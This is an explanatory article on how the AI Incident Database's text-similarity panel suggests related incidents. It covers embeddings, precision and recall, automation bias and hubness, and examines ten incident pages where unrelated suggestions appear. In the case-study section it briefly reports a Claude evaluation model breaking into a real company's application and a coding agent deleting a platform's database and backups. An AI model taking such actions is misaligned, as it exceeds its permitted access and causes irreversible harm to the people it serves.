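# Retrieval errors in safety knowledge bases and what they teach about semantic search for oversight

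## How safety databases use text similarity to suggest related records

Semantic search uses a neural network to rank records by how similar their texts are in meaning, while ordinary search looks for shared words. Databases of AI failures and of software vulnerabilities use it to suggest related records. The suggestions save work, because nobody can reread thousands of reports each time a new one arrives, but some are plainly wrong. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, shows readers a panel of "similar incidents" and asks them to flag any that are unrelated. How much a wrong suggestion matters depends on what the reader needs the link for.

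### Who reads these databases, and what a link does

AI incident databases are modelled on those in aviation and computer security. The central catalogue in security is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly known software flaw one identifier so that vendors and analysts can be sure they mean the same flaw. CVE held more than 141,000 entries when the AI Incident Database launched in November 2020, according to *When AI Systems Fail*, the Partnership on AI post that introduced the new database. The AI Incident Database's editors collect news stories and other public documents about harmful events. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as making similar incidents less likely. By November 2025 the archive held more than 1,200 incidents, according to *The AI Incident Database*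 (2025), a VCU blog post.

Partnership on AI's intended readers include product managers and corporate risk officers. One of its examples is a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. A search for "translate" returns incident 72, in which a system translated a user's "good morning" as "attack them" and police arrested the user. The incident gives the risk officer a precedent and a concrete reason to ask, for instance, that the product label machine translations. If the search had returned something else, the company would have had a different precedent or none.

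Editors also need links to decide whether the database already covers a newly reported event. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes this step as still manual, with a bottleneck as volume grows and some inconsistency between editors' judgments. It therefore treats the task as a ranking problem and sorts past incidents by their similarity to the new report. Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson (2022), in *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents*, had already built a tool of this kind for the database as a student project, to catch duplicates and help people see trends.

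Trend data depends on how well editors identify duplicates. MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, a tracker that uses data from the AI Incident Database, charts incident counts and the share of incidents in each domain. An event is counted twice in these charts if an editor misses a duplicate, and one is left out if an editor merges two events that merely sound alike. Regulators will face the same problem because the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to national authorities, and an authority that receives many reports has to work out how many separate events they describe.

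Security analysts can often link records by a shared identifier, which is less ambiguous than similar wording. The GCVE initiative (2026) runs a public vulnerability database for defenders, response teams and vendors, combining records from more than 25 sources. GCVE's *Vulnerability-Lookup* describes the software behind the database, which can correlate records across sources by vulnerability identifier and lets users group related advisories into "bundles" by hand. Newspaper stories about chatbots have no such identifier, so any link between two stories has to be inferred from their wording.

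### From a text to a list of suggestions

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text. A good embedding network assigns similar lists to texts with related meanings, even when the texts share few words. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three invented numbers to show the arithmetic.

| Record | Description | Embedding |
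|---|---|---|
| A | A robotaxi blocked an ambulance on an emergency call. | (2, 2, 1) |
| B | A self-driving cab stopped in front of a fire engine. | (2, 1, 2) |
| C | A chatbot made up court rulings that a lawyer then cited. | (−1, 2, 2) |

Each list can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to a point in space. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It equals the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A's length is the square root of 4 + 4 + 1, which is 3, and B and C also have length 3.

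For A and B the products are 4, 2 and 2, which add up to 8. Dividing by 3 × 3 gives a score of 0.89. For A and C the products are −2, 4 and 2, which add up to 4, so the score is 0.44. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. A is therefore closer to B than to C, as a reader would want, even though the descriptions of A and B share no word that would help a keyword search.

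The program then sorts all the records by score and shows the k highest, which is called a top-k list. The designer chooses k. A reader of record A sees the fire engine record if k is 1, and also sees the record about the lawyer and the made-up rulings if k is 2, because it is the only other record left.

Now suppose a new report arrives about a trading program that flooded a stock exchange with mistaken orders, and its embedding is (1, −2, 2). Its scores are 0.44 with B, 0 with A and −0.11 with C. None of the three records is about finance, but the search still returns B, the fire engine, as the nearest neighbour. It would return a record even if every score were negative. Ranking only compares the records in the database with each other, so the top result can be irrelevant.

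A designer can prevent this with a minimum score, below which the program shows nothing. In the toy example, a cutoff of 0.5 would remove both bad suggestions and keep the good one, but only because the numbers were chosen to be tidy. Broce and colleagues describe a ranking but mention no cutoff. Their tool passed the first 2,000 tokens of a report (roughly 2,000 words) through Longformer, a network built for long documents. It then used cosine similarity to compare the resulting embedding with a stored embedding for each incident, which was the average of the embeddings of that incident's reports. It returned the highest-scoring incidents as "likely candidates". This design is reasonable for an editor checking for duplicates, who will open the candidates anyway. A reader who sees the same list under a heading such as "similar incidents" has less reason to suspect that it might contain nothing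 similar.

### Wrong links and missing links

This example uses record A again, but in a database of realistic size and with a panel that lists five suggestions. The reader opens all five. Three are useful: the fire engine, a second blocked ambulance, and a robotaxi that drove into the scene of a fire. The other two are about a taxi app that overcharged its customers and a hospital's faulty scheduling software. In this example, someone has also read the whole database and found six incidents relevant to the reader's question.

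Precision is the share of the suggested records that are relevant, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of the relevant records that the search returned, here 3 of 6, or 50%. Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto, in *Retrieval Evaluation*, write both as fractions with the same numerator, the number of records that are both relevant and retrieved. Both measures apply to sets, and Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* extends them to rankings by taking the top k results as the set. Longer lists tend to raise recall and lower precision. If the panel grew to ten suggestions and picked up two more of the relevant incidents, recall would rise to 5 of 6, or 83%, while precision would fall to 5 of 10, or 50%.

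A fixed list length also limits precision. If only one relevant incident exists, a five-item list cannot exceed 20% precision, however good the embedding. Rare kinds of failure, which may be the ones a safety team most wants to understand, will therefore have the least precise lists.

Showing a wrong link lowers precision, and omitting a correct one lowers recall. Readers are much more likely to notice a wrong link, because they can open it and object. They discover a missing link only by searching in some other way. Their complaints can therefore help to estimate precision but contain almost no information about recall.

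Both measures also need somebody to decide what is relevant, and a document can match a query closely without being relevant. A University of Cambridge lecture on retrieval gives the example of a document about a speech. At the heart of the speech was an attack on the wine lobby for playing down the role of red and white wine in drunk driving. The document closely matches the words of a query about wine and heart attacks, but it is useless to the person who typed the query. Embeddings are meant to reduce such confusions between words, but relevance still depends on what the person needed to know.

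### What counts as similar

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important role. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing, that editors attach to an incident, and one incident can have many reports. In the guide's example, a local newspaper describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, and a regulator later issues a notice that it is investigating the obstruction. Editors add the notice to the existing incident because the event is the same.

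A variant is a separate event from a known incident, but it must involve the same AI system and have substantially similar causes and harms. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced the category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, when they expected generative models to make the number of incidents rise almost vertically. They also hoped that large collections of variants would become data for safety testing. Their definition required "the same causative factors", which is stricter than the current wording.

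Events that fail the variant test may still count as related incidents if they share a meaningful actor, mechanism, campaign, response or history of litigation. The weakest term in the editors' vocabulary is "similar incident", the phrase at the top of the panel. Atherton and McGregor reserve it for "an informal research observation that two events resemble each other", and they don't accept it as a substitute for a documented relationship.

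Paeth and colleagues describe accidents that involve the same vehicle models and systems but have separate entries in the database. In one, a vehicle braked unexpectedly on a highway, and in another, the system misidentified a stop sign. These two accidents pass the shared-system test but fail the variant test because their causes differ, and they are obviously not reports of a single event. Under the 2026 guide, a related-incident link is the safer choice.

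A similarity score is unreliable for such a pair. Two accident reports about the same model of car will probably land close together because they share a subject and a style. The detail that separates them may take up only one sentence. Paeth and colleagues note that reports of these accidents often contain no technical information that would distinguish them, and an embedding can't recover a cause the text never mentions. The regulator's notice and the newspaper story could easily land too far apart, since they describe one event in very different kinds of writing. The editors ask separately about event, system, cause and harm, but cosine similarity combines whatever the network encoded about all four into one number.

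Companies that consult the database may need another kind of match. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes how Trustible, an AI governance firm, compares its clients' AI systems with past incidents. Matching by tool name can return many irrelevant incidents, because a popular model is used in many applications unlike the client's, and can miss the most instructive incident if it involves a different model. Trustible instead has a language model write a short statement of each system's purpose, then compares the embeddings of those statements. A company with a coding assistant can then find an incident in which a code-completion tool produced unlicensed code, even though the two run on different systems. That match fails the first criterion of the variant test, but the company still wants to see it.

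The same suggestion can be an error for an editor checking for duplicates and a useful analogy for a risk officer. Some suggestions help nobody because they share no event, cause, system or harm that is relevant to any task, and the term "spurious match" fits only those. Kornilova and colleagues point out that the database is biased towards events that drew media or academic attention, so the absence of a matching incident is not evidence that a system is safe.

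### Automation bias

A wrong suggestion does little damage if the reader checks it. The tendency not to check is automation bias, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It has two forms. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a commission error as following an automated directive without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. An editor makes this error by filing a report under the wrong incident because that incident came first in the list. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid didn't detect it, as when an editor creates a second record for an old event because the existing record wasn't in the list.

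Skitka measured both in a flight simulation with 80 students, who used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right. On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed the bad advice an average of 3.92 times. Even so, students with the aid gave more correct responses over the whole session (88.67 against 83.68), so taking it away would have removed the bias but made the overall results worse.

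The effect isn't limited to novices or cockpits, although an editor at a desk has more time to check suggestions than students using a joystick. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found the effect in experts too, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than a control group did without the software.

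Omission errors are harder to study because an experiment has to include cases where the system offers nothing and the participant can still act. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared West Point cadets with the general public, could measure only commission errors because respondents had no chance to correct information before they received a treatment.

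## Wrong matches on the pages of the AI Incident Database

### The 2022 similarity tool

The panel of similar incidents grew out of the tool built by Broce and colleagues, a capstone team at Oregon State University. When they announced it in August 2022, the database held about 1,600 reports. Editors were already using the tool to check new submissions against existing records. The public could try it on the report submission form, where pasting at least 256 characters of text brought up a box of "Semantically Related Incidents". A panel on every incident page was planned but did not yet exist.

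Longformer, the network inside the tool, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a list of numbers for each one. A search needs only one list per text, so the students used the list for a special token at the start of the text as the report's embedding. This list holds some information about the whole text. The students used Longformer as the research institute AllenAI had trained it, and built the tool so that somebody could later swap in a different model. Longer inputs slowed the program, and the students considered 2,000 tokens enough for almost every text in the database.

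The program updates an incident's average embedding as reports arrive. When an incident with four reports gains a fifth, the program can multiply the stored average by 4/5 and the new report's embedding by 1/5, then add the two. This gives the average of all five without processing the first four again. A twenty-second report gets a weight of only 1/22, so the average for a well-covered incident barely changes. The students hoped that accuracy would improve as reports accumulated.

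The test held out one report at a time and checked which incident the tool matched it to. About 94% of the time, the tool chose the report's own incident. That is a good result for an editor looking for duplicates, but reports about the same event are easy to match because they share names, places and often whole sentences. The AI Incident Database page for Incident 2, an accident in an Amazon warehouse, includes two reports with identical opening lines. The test must also have left out every incident with a single report, because removing that report leaves nothing to match it to, while an incident with 30 reports could supply 30 test cases. More importantly for the panel, the test did not measure whether the tool could find a different but similar event.

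Broce and colleagues reported that the tool gave odd results for inputs of only a few sentences, because Longformer tends to represent short passages and long articles differently. They also noticed that incidents with few reports might be less likely to get high similarity scores, a potential bias that they said needed more research. If the bias is real, it mainly lowers the scores of new incidents, which have had less time to collect reports.

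### Chatbot therapists and a court algorithm

*Incident 951* in the AI Incident Database concerns Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. The American Psychological Association had warned US regulators about chatbots on the service that allegedly posed as licensed therapists. The record connects the warning to a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide and a 17-year-old in Texas who allegedly became violent towards his parents. It has one report from the BBC and one from The New York Times.

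On a copy of the page from August 2026, the panel has two parts. The first, "Selected by our editors", contains a complaint by digital rights groups that Meta and Character.AI enabled unlicensed therapy by chatbots. The second, "By textual similarity", contains three incidents from 2016:

- the poor performance of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend (21 reports)
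- a collection of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot (22 reports)
- "Northpointe Risk Models" (15 reports)

Northpointe is the company that developed COMPAS, so two of the three places went to the same firm's software.

The three suggestions are spurious matches, because the similarities are no use to somebody investigating chatbots that pose as therapists. People died in some of the Tesla crashes, and COMPAS, a little like a chatbot therapist, makes a judgment about a person that a professional might otherwise make.

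Both parts of the panel also omit Incidents 826 and 863, which an editor's note describes as closely related because they cover the Florida and Texas teenagers individually. All three records name Character.ai as the implicated system, so a simple lookup by system name would have connected them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 826*, on the Florida case, has 38 reports. A reader who sees COMPAS in the panel will probably notice that something is wrong, but will learn about those reports only by reading the editor's note.

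### A security robot on two pages

Incident 863 is the Texas case in which a mother sued Character.ai, alleging that its chatbots had encouraged her autistic son to harm himself and consider violence. On a July 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 863*, the editors matched it with a case in which the company's chatbots reportedly exposed an 11-year-old to sexual and violent content. The matches based on textual similarity are a security robot that rolled over a child in a shopping mall (27 reports), inappropriate videos on YouTube Kids (14) and a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a faulty face recognition match (11).

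The YouTube Kids match is arguably relevant, since both incidents involve a product that exposed minors to harmful content, and a child safety officer might reasonably want to read about both. The security robot also harmed a child, but by driving into them. The wrongful arrest has no connection useful to anyone working on chatbots.

The mall security robot also appears on the page for Incident 2, where it is a reasonable match. In December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. A March 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database page lists as matches the security robot and an industrial robot that killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany. The Volkswagen case is a close analogy because both machines hurt people at work. The security robot is a looser one, but it still involves a robot injuring a bystander in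 a commercial building.

### Ten incidents compared

The table below adds a convenience sample of seven incidents to these three. Six came up in searches for Character.ai, deepfakes, Tesla Autopilot and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and the seventh, about a delivery robot, was hand-picked.

Incident 826, the Florida teenager's death, is one of the seven. Its textual matches are the security robot again, a Tesla driver who died while watching a film, and an Alexa speaker that played pornography when someone asked for a children's song. The Alexa match is arguable for the same reason as the YouTube Kids match.

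*Incident 903* in the AI Incident Database is about a fake pornographic video of Cara Hunter, a Northern Irish politician, that spread on WhatsApp weeks before an election in 2022. Editors linked it to a similar attack on Kate Isaacs, a campaigner against image-based abuse. The tool instead returned a British algorithm for detecting benefit fraud, false debt notices from an Australian government system, and a face recognition trial at London's Notting Hill Carnival. All three involve public authorities in Britain or Australia. The tool may have matched the stories by their setting, but the page shows no scores that would confirm this.

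The newest record is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1629* (2026). During a cybersecurity evaluation, a research version of Anthropic's Claude model reportedly scanned about 9,000 internet targets and broke into a real company's application. It stopped after recognising that the host was real. In a copy of the page from November 2026, the suggested related incidents are biased sentiment analysis, a tool that gave high toxicity scores to text about women and minorities, and, again, Northpointe's risk models.

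Driving incidents have much better panels. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 320* covers a Tesla that hit a parked fire truck while on Autopilot, and all three of its suggestions are about automated driving. So are the suggestions on *Incident 711*, which covers a US safety regulator's investigation of Autopilot. *インシデント 813*, the Japanese page for the delivery robot that knocked over an Arizona State University employee, has the same three suggestions as *Incident 711*, in a different order. These last two pages come from the database's staging site, a version for testing changes.

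| Incident | Suggestions by textual similarity, with number of reports | Related? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident 951: chatbots posing as therapists | COMPAS (21), Tesla crashes (22), Northpointe (15) | None |
| Incident 863: chatbot and Texas teenager | Security robot (27), YouTube Kids (14), Detroit arrest (11) | One arguable |
| Incident 826: chatbot and Florida teenager | Security robot (27), Tesla driver's death (29), Alexa (16) | One arguable |
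| Incident 903: deepfake of a politician | Benefit fraud algorithm (6), Australian debt notices (39), Notting Hill trial (4) | None |
| Incident 1629: Claude evaluation breach | Sentiment analysis (6), Northpointe (15), toxicity scores (8) | None |
| Incident 2: robot and bear repellent | Volkswagen robot (no count), security robot (27) | Both |
| Incident 320: Tesla and fire truck | Tesla crashes (22), sleeping Tesla driver (23), Google car and bus (27) | All three |
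| Incident 711: Autopilot investigation | Tesla crashes (22), Uber death (25), Google car and bus (28) | All three |
| Incident 813: delivery robot | Uber death (25), Google car and bus (28), Tesla crashes (22) | All three |
| Incident 1424: deleted database | No panel | – |

A suggestion counts as related here if it shares a system, a cause or a specific kind of harm with the incident on the page. Of the 26 suggestions, 11 are related, 2 are arguable and 13 are unrelated. If "related" meant involving the same company's product, only three would count, all about Teslas.

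The last row covers the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424*, in which a coding agent reportedly deleted the database and backups of an online course platform. A June 2026 copy of that page lists no similar incidents, either from the editors or from the tool. The tool may have abstained because it found nothing good enough to show. But it showed three unrelated incidents for the Claude breach, so it is more likely that nobody had run it for this record.

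Thirteen out of 26 is not a reliable estimate of the error rate. Two of the ten incidents concern individual teenagers and a third draws on both of their cases, so the sample counts one type of failure several times. Searches for other topics would have produced a different mix, and another reader might judge the borderline cases differently. The sample is also small. Five of the nine pages with suggestions have none that is clearly related, but even if those nine had been chosen at random, the true share of such pages could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 86%. A usable estimate would need a few hundred randomly chosen incident numbers and at least two people judging the suggestions independently.

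The pages also don't show what readers did. A risk officer might have spent an hour on COMPAS because of the panel on Incident 951, or every visitor might have ignored it. Finding out would take click records or an experiment.

The sample does show that plainly wrong suggestions appear on live pages. All 11 related suggestions are on pages about cars and robots, while none of the 15 suggestions on the pages about chatbots, fake video and an AI agent is clearly related.

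### Old incidents and heavily reported ones

Most of the tool's suggestions are incidents with many reports. The median is 22 reports among the 25 suggestions with a report count. Six of the same pages also have an incident that editors chose, and those incidents have between one and eight reports each.

Five incidents fill 14 of the 26 places. The Tesla collection appears on four pages, the security robot on three, and the Uber death and Northpointe on two each. The collision between a Google car and a bus also appears on three pages, apparently as one record that editors later retitled. Much of the repetition is harmless, because pages about driving ought to share suggestions. The Tesla collection is also broad, and its page in the AI Incident Database even includes a report on the Uber death. It is harder to explain why the Tesla crashes appear on the page about therapists, or why Northpointe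 appears on both that page and the page about Claude.

Coincidence could explain some of this. The five pages without a clearly related suggestion have 15 suggestions, which form 90 pairs across different pages. If the tool had picked at random, the chance of at least one match would be about 7% with 1,200 incidents to choose from and about 26% with only 300. The pages share two suggestions, Northpointe and the security robot, but the two pages with the robot are both about Character.ai and a teenager, so their texts are alike. Northpointe's second appearance suggests that the tool favours certain records, but it is too little evidence to prove it.

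Broce and colleagues suspected a bias towards heavily reported incidents, which would produce a list like this one. Averaging many reports moves an incident's embedding towards the centre of the collection, closer to unrelated texts. But this bias cannot be the whole explanation. The Notting Hill trial has only four reports, and two other suggestions have six. Incident 826 is a stronger counterexample. It has more reports than any suggestion in the table except the Australian debt notices, and it concerns the same company and the same kind of harm as Incidents 951 and 863. It also shares a Washington Post article with Incident 863. A search that favoured heavily reported incidents should have put it at the top of both lists.

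The incidents' age fits the pattern better. The newest of the 26 suggestions is the Detroit arrest, from January 2020. On each of the five pages without a clearly related suggestion, the incident that editors chose happened after the students released the tool in August 2022. The simplest explanation is that the tool still compares new incidents with an old set of embeddings. The students designed it to fetch new reports and update that set, but the updates seem to have stopped at some point. The database's maintainers could check this inference by looking at which incidents the set contains.

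An outdated set would explain why the panel works for cars and robots. It would contain many crashes to match with a new one, but none of the Character.ai cases, which all came later. But it would not fully explain the ranking. The Alexa incident must be in the set, because the tool suggested it for Incident 826. A voice assistant that exposes a child to pornography is a better match for chatbots that harm teenagers than a collection of car crashes is, yet the tool placed the crashes on the page for Incident 951 and left Alexa out.

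The Claude breach is the best evidence that old data is still a problem. Editors created the record on 8 August 2026, so its suggestions cannot be left over from an earlier version of the page. Yet the newest suggested incident is from October 2017. Editors had divided what Anthropic disclosed into separate incidents and attached an abridged version of one Anthropic report to four of them. An up-to-date search should easily find records that share a document. The tool may have run before the other records had embeddings, but that would not explain why it found nothing from the previous eight years.

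### What has changed since 2022

The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 951*, a Japanese copy from October 2025, has the same three textual matches as the August 2026 page, in the same order. *Incidente 863*, a Spanish copy from September 2025, also has the same three matches as the July 2026 page. Both older copies come from the staging site, which may lag behind the live one, so these suggestions have probably lasted for at least ten months.

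Other parts of these pages did change. Incident 863 gained a third report, and its automatic risk classification moved from overreliance to exposure to toxic content. The COMPAS record lost a report and gained the word "Reportedly" in its title. The editors' choices for Incident 951 also changed. In October 2025, its panel included Incidents 826 and 863, which the editor's note describes as closely related. By August 2026, the editors' part of the panel contained only the complaint about unlicensed therapy, and the tool's part did not make up for the loss of the other two.

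Each of these copies has a link above the textual matches labeled "Did our AI mess up? Flag the unrelated incidents". COMPAS was still on the page about therapists after ten months. Either no reader flagged it or the flags did not lead to its removal, and the pages do not show which. Readers may have had little reason to flag it, since the match is too obviously wrong to need a warning.

It is unclear whether the database still uses Longformer. The students designed the tool to be easy to replace, and better options for this data now exist. In 2025, *Automating AI Failure Tracking* compared several ways of ranking the database's incidents. Trustible's matching method uses generative AI, but Kornilova and colleagues do not mention the panel in their August 2026 post about that method. If the maintainers have replaced Longformer, the change has not improved the suggestions on the Claude page.

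Editors, at least, do not have to rely on the tool to catch duplicates. In the October 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor tell them to search by hand for likely company names, systems, locations, case names and distinctive phrases before creating a new incident. They say the numbered list of incidents is the fastest way to check for an existing record. A search for the company's name would have linked the three Character.ai incidents, because all three use it.

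## Why nearest neighbours can be unrelated

Outdated embeddings are probably not the only reason car crashes and a court algorithm appeared on the page for Incident 951. Research on embeddings suggests several other possible causes, which produce different kinds of error.

### Hubs

A hub is a record that appears in the results for very many queries, including unrelated ones. Hubness is usually measured from N_k(x), the number of queries whose top-k list contains record x. On a site where every record has its own panel of k suggestions, the average of N_k is k, because there are as many panels as records. Hubness is high when a few records appear in far more lists than average.

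Researchers measure this with the skewness of N_k. For n records, the formula is:

skewness = (1/n) × Σ ((N_k(x) − μ) / σ)³

μ is the mean of the counts and σ their standard deviation. Cubing the deviations lets one count far above the mean outweigh many counts slightly below it, while a symmetrical spread gives a skewness of 0. Suppose ten incidents each have a panel of three suggestions. One incident appears on all nine other pages, three appear on three pages each, and six appear on two each. The mean is 3 and the skewness is about 2.4.

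Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, consider a skewness of 3 already high. They credit Radovanović and colleagues, who showed in 2010 that hubs occur in many kinds of data. Hubs arise because distances between points become nearly equal in spaces with many dimensions. Nielsen's team illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points. In three dimensions the distances vary widely, but in 300 dimensions most are close to 25 and none is below 20. When every record is almost equally far from a query, a tiny difference in distance decides which one ranks first.

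Records near the centre of the data can be the nearest neighbours of queries they are unrelated to. If x and q are the positions of a record and a query, measured from the centre, the squared distance between them is |x|² + |q|² − 2x·q. In many dimensions, two unrelated vectors are almost at right angles, so the last term is close to zero. The nearest record is then the one with the smallest |x|, whatever the query is about. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it instead favours records whose vectors point close to the average direction of the whole collection.

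Simulations in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) show that the effect grows with the number of dimensions. *GICDM* (2026) finds that the share of "antihubs", points that appear in no other point's nearest-neighbour list, also rises with dimension in random data. In an incident database, an antihub would be a record that never appears in any panel of suggestions.

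A hub can be relevant to the items it appears beside. Nielsen and colleagues found that language models very often rank common words such as "the" among the most likely next words, and that these predictions are often correct. Similarly, the collection of Tesla crashes is a relevant result on pages about driving.

*HypRAG* (Madhu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) measured hubness in a realistic search task by running 6,980 queries against 100,000 passages from MS MARCO, a web-search test collection, and counting how often each passage appeared in a top-10 list. The paper compared ways of pooling, the step that combines a network's separate lists of numbers for each token into one embedding for the text. Its own model, HyTE-FH, works in a curved space meant to put general texts near the centre and specific ones further out. EucBERT is a conventional model of the same size.

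| Model | Pooling method | Skewness of N_10 | Passages never retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyTE-FH | Special token only | 141.4 | 97.45% |
| EucBERT | Plain average of tokens | 71.3 | 74.30% |
| HyTE-FH | Average weighted towards specific tokens | 17.0 | 61.60% |

The baseline for the last column is 30.2%. The queries returned only 69,800 results, so at least that share of the passages would have gone unretrieved even if none had appeared twice. With the special token, about 2,550 passages made up all the results, appearing an average of 27 times each. Changing only the pooling in HyTE-FH cut the skewness by 88%, and the model's average score on a broad set of embedding tests rose from 49.3 to 56.4. The comparison with EucBERT is harder to interpret because the type of space changed as well as the pooling.

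The incident tool also takes its embedding from a special token. Longformer is a different network, so these numbers do not carry over, but they are a good reason to measure N_k for the tool. Measuring it would take one pass over the stored embeddings and no human judgments.

A newer embedding model might not help. *From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 embedding models on 11 datasets and measured how evenly documents appeared in the top 100 results. Models derived from text-generating language models, which include many recent ones, gave more uneven results on all but one dataset. Some unevenness is legitimate, since some documents answer more queries than others.

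### How averaging could create hubs

The incident tool has another possible source of hubs, because it stores one average embedding per incident. A simple model shows how this could favour heavily reported incidents. Suppose each report's embedding is the sum of three parts:

- g, which all reports in the database share, such as news style and the subject of AI harm
- t, the topic of the incident
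- e, noise peculiar to one report, such as the journalist's wording

Assume that these parts are at right angles to each other, and that the noise in one report is at right angles to the noise in another. Let the parts have squared lengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. These add up to 1, so each report's embedding has length 1.

Averaging n reports leaves g and t unchanged, because every report of the incident contains both. The noise partly cancels, so its squared length falls to 0.3/n. The average therefore has length √(0.7 + 0.3/n), which shrinks as n grows.

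Now a new report arrives about something unrelated. It shares only g with the incident, so the products of their matching numbers add up to 0.5. Dividing by the two lengths gives the cosine:

cosine = 0.5 / √(0.7 + 0.3/n)

| Reports averaged | Cosine with an unrelated report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.57 |
| 22 | 0.59 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 |

The incident's score has risen by almost a fifth, although it is no more relevant than before. Suppose another incident has two reports and is somewhat relevant, and let r be the cosine between its topic part and the new report's. This second incident scores (0.5 + 0.2r) / 0.92, so it outranks the unrelated incident, which has 22 reports and scores 0.59, only if r is above about 0.23. A relevant incident with a single report needs an r of about 0.46.

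A broad incident would gain even more. The Tesla record covers several crashes, so its reports' topics would partly cancel too. In the extreme case where no two of its 22 reports shared a topic, its score with an unrelated report would be 0.69. A relevant incident with two reports would then need an r of about 0.69 to score higher.

Most of the rise comes from the first few reports. An incident with four reports gets about 70% of the maximum rise, so the appearance of the Notting Hill trial, which has four, is a weaker objection to this explanation than it first seemed. But averaging cannot explain why Incident 826 is missing from the other Character.ai pages, because the model gives it a score of about 0.83 with a report on the same topic.

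The three squared lengths are invented, and the explanation is untested on the database's own embeddings. Real noise would cancel less where newspapers copied each other's text. The maintainers could test the explanation by averaging random samples of one, two, four and 20 reports from the same incident and comparing each average with unrelated reports. If the similarity scores did not rise with sample size, averaging would not be the cause.

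### The dimension limit

A better network or a different formula can reduce hubs, but embedding-based retrieval also has a hard limit. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any fixed number of dimensions, a large enough database has combinations of k records that no query can return as its top k.

The proof requires a margin: every record on a list must score at least 2γ higher than every record off it. Two different lists then need two query embeddings that are at least 2γ apart. Draw a ball of radius γ around each of these embeddings. The balls do not overlap, and since every embedding has length 1, they all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so at most (1 + 1/γ)^d small balls fit. If n records have C(n, k) possible lists of length k, a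 search that can produce all of them must satisfy:

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

A database of 1,200 incidents allows about 287 million possible lists of three suggestions per page. With Weller and colleagues' typical margin of γ = 0.1, the formula requires at least nine dimensions, and ordinary embeddings have hundreds.

The formula gives only a minimum, so Weller's team also tested how many dimensions are needed in practice. Instead of using a language model, they had an optimiser adjust the embeddings directly until every pair of records was the top two results for some query. For 100 records the formula requires four dimensions, but the optimiser needed more than 18. A curve fitted to their results suggests that about 60 dimensions would be enough for every pair among 1,200 records, and that 1,024 would be enough for about four million records. The limit may therefore matter for web search,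 but it almost certainly doesn't explain why a court algorithm appeared on a page about chatbots.

The theorem also shows only that some errors are possible. It does not predict how often they occur, because real users ask for a tiny fraction of the possible lists. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance which types of combination will fail.

### LIMIT and the replies to it

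To test real models, Weller's team built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short documents that each list things an invented person likes. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two documents are correct. The correct documents all describe people from the same group of 46, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair of them.

A person could answer these questions with a word search, but leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100. BM25, a standard formula for ranking by shared words, came close to a perfect score. In a smaller version of the test with only the 46 relevant documents, no embedding model placed all the correct documents even in its top 20.

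Word matching, in turn, handles synonyms poorly. When the researchers replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while the score for Qwen3, an embedding model, fell by 38.9%. BM25 then did worse than most of the embedding models.

The small version also provides evidence that dimension is not the main difficulty. The optimiser could fit all the pairs among 46 documents into 12 dimensions, while the models that failed had 1,024 to 4,096. Several replies in 2026 took up this point. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) kept each model's document embeddings fixed and searched directly for the best embedding of each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, a query embedding existed that would have returned at least 95% of the right documents. The models' own query embeddings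 rarely returned more than 50%, and often less than 25%.

Wikum and colleagues trained a 2,560-dimension Qwen3 model on LIMIT until it answered the training queries perfectly, but it found only 6.8% of the correct documents for new queries about the same 46 people. They also built a task, which they call contrived, where a perfect query encoder exists but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to find it. They note that better training might close some of the gap on the real datasets.

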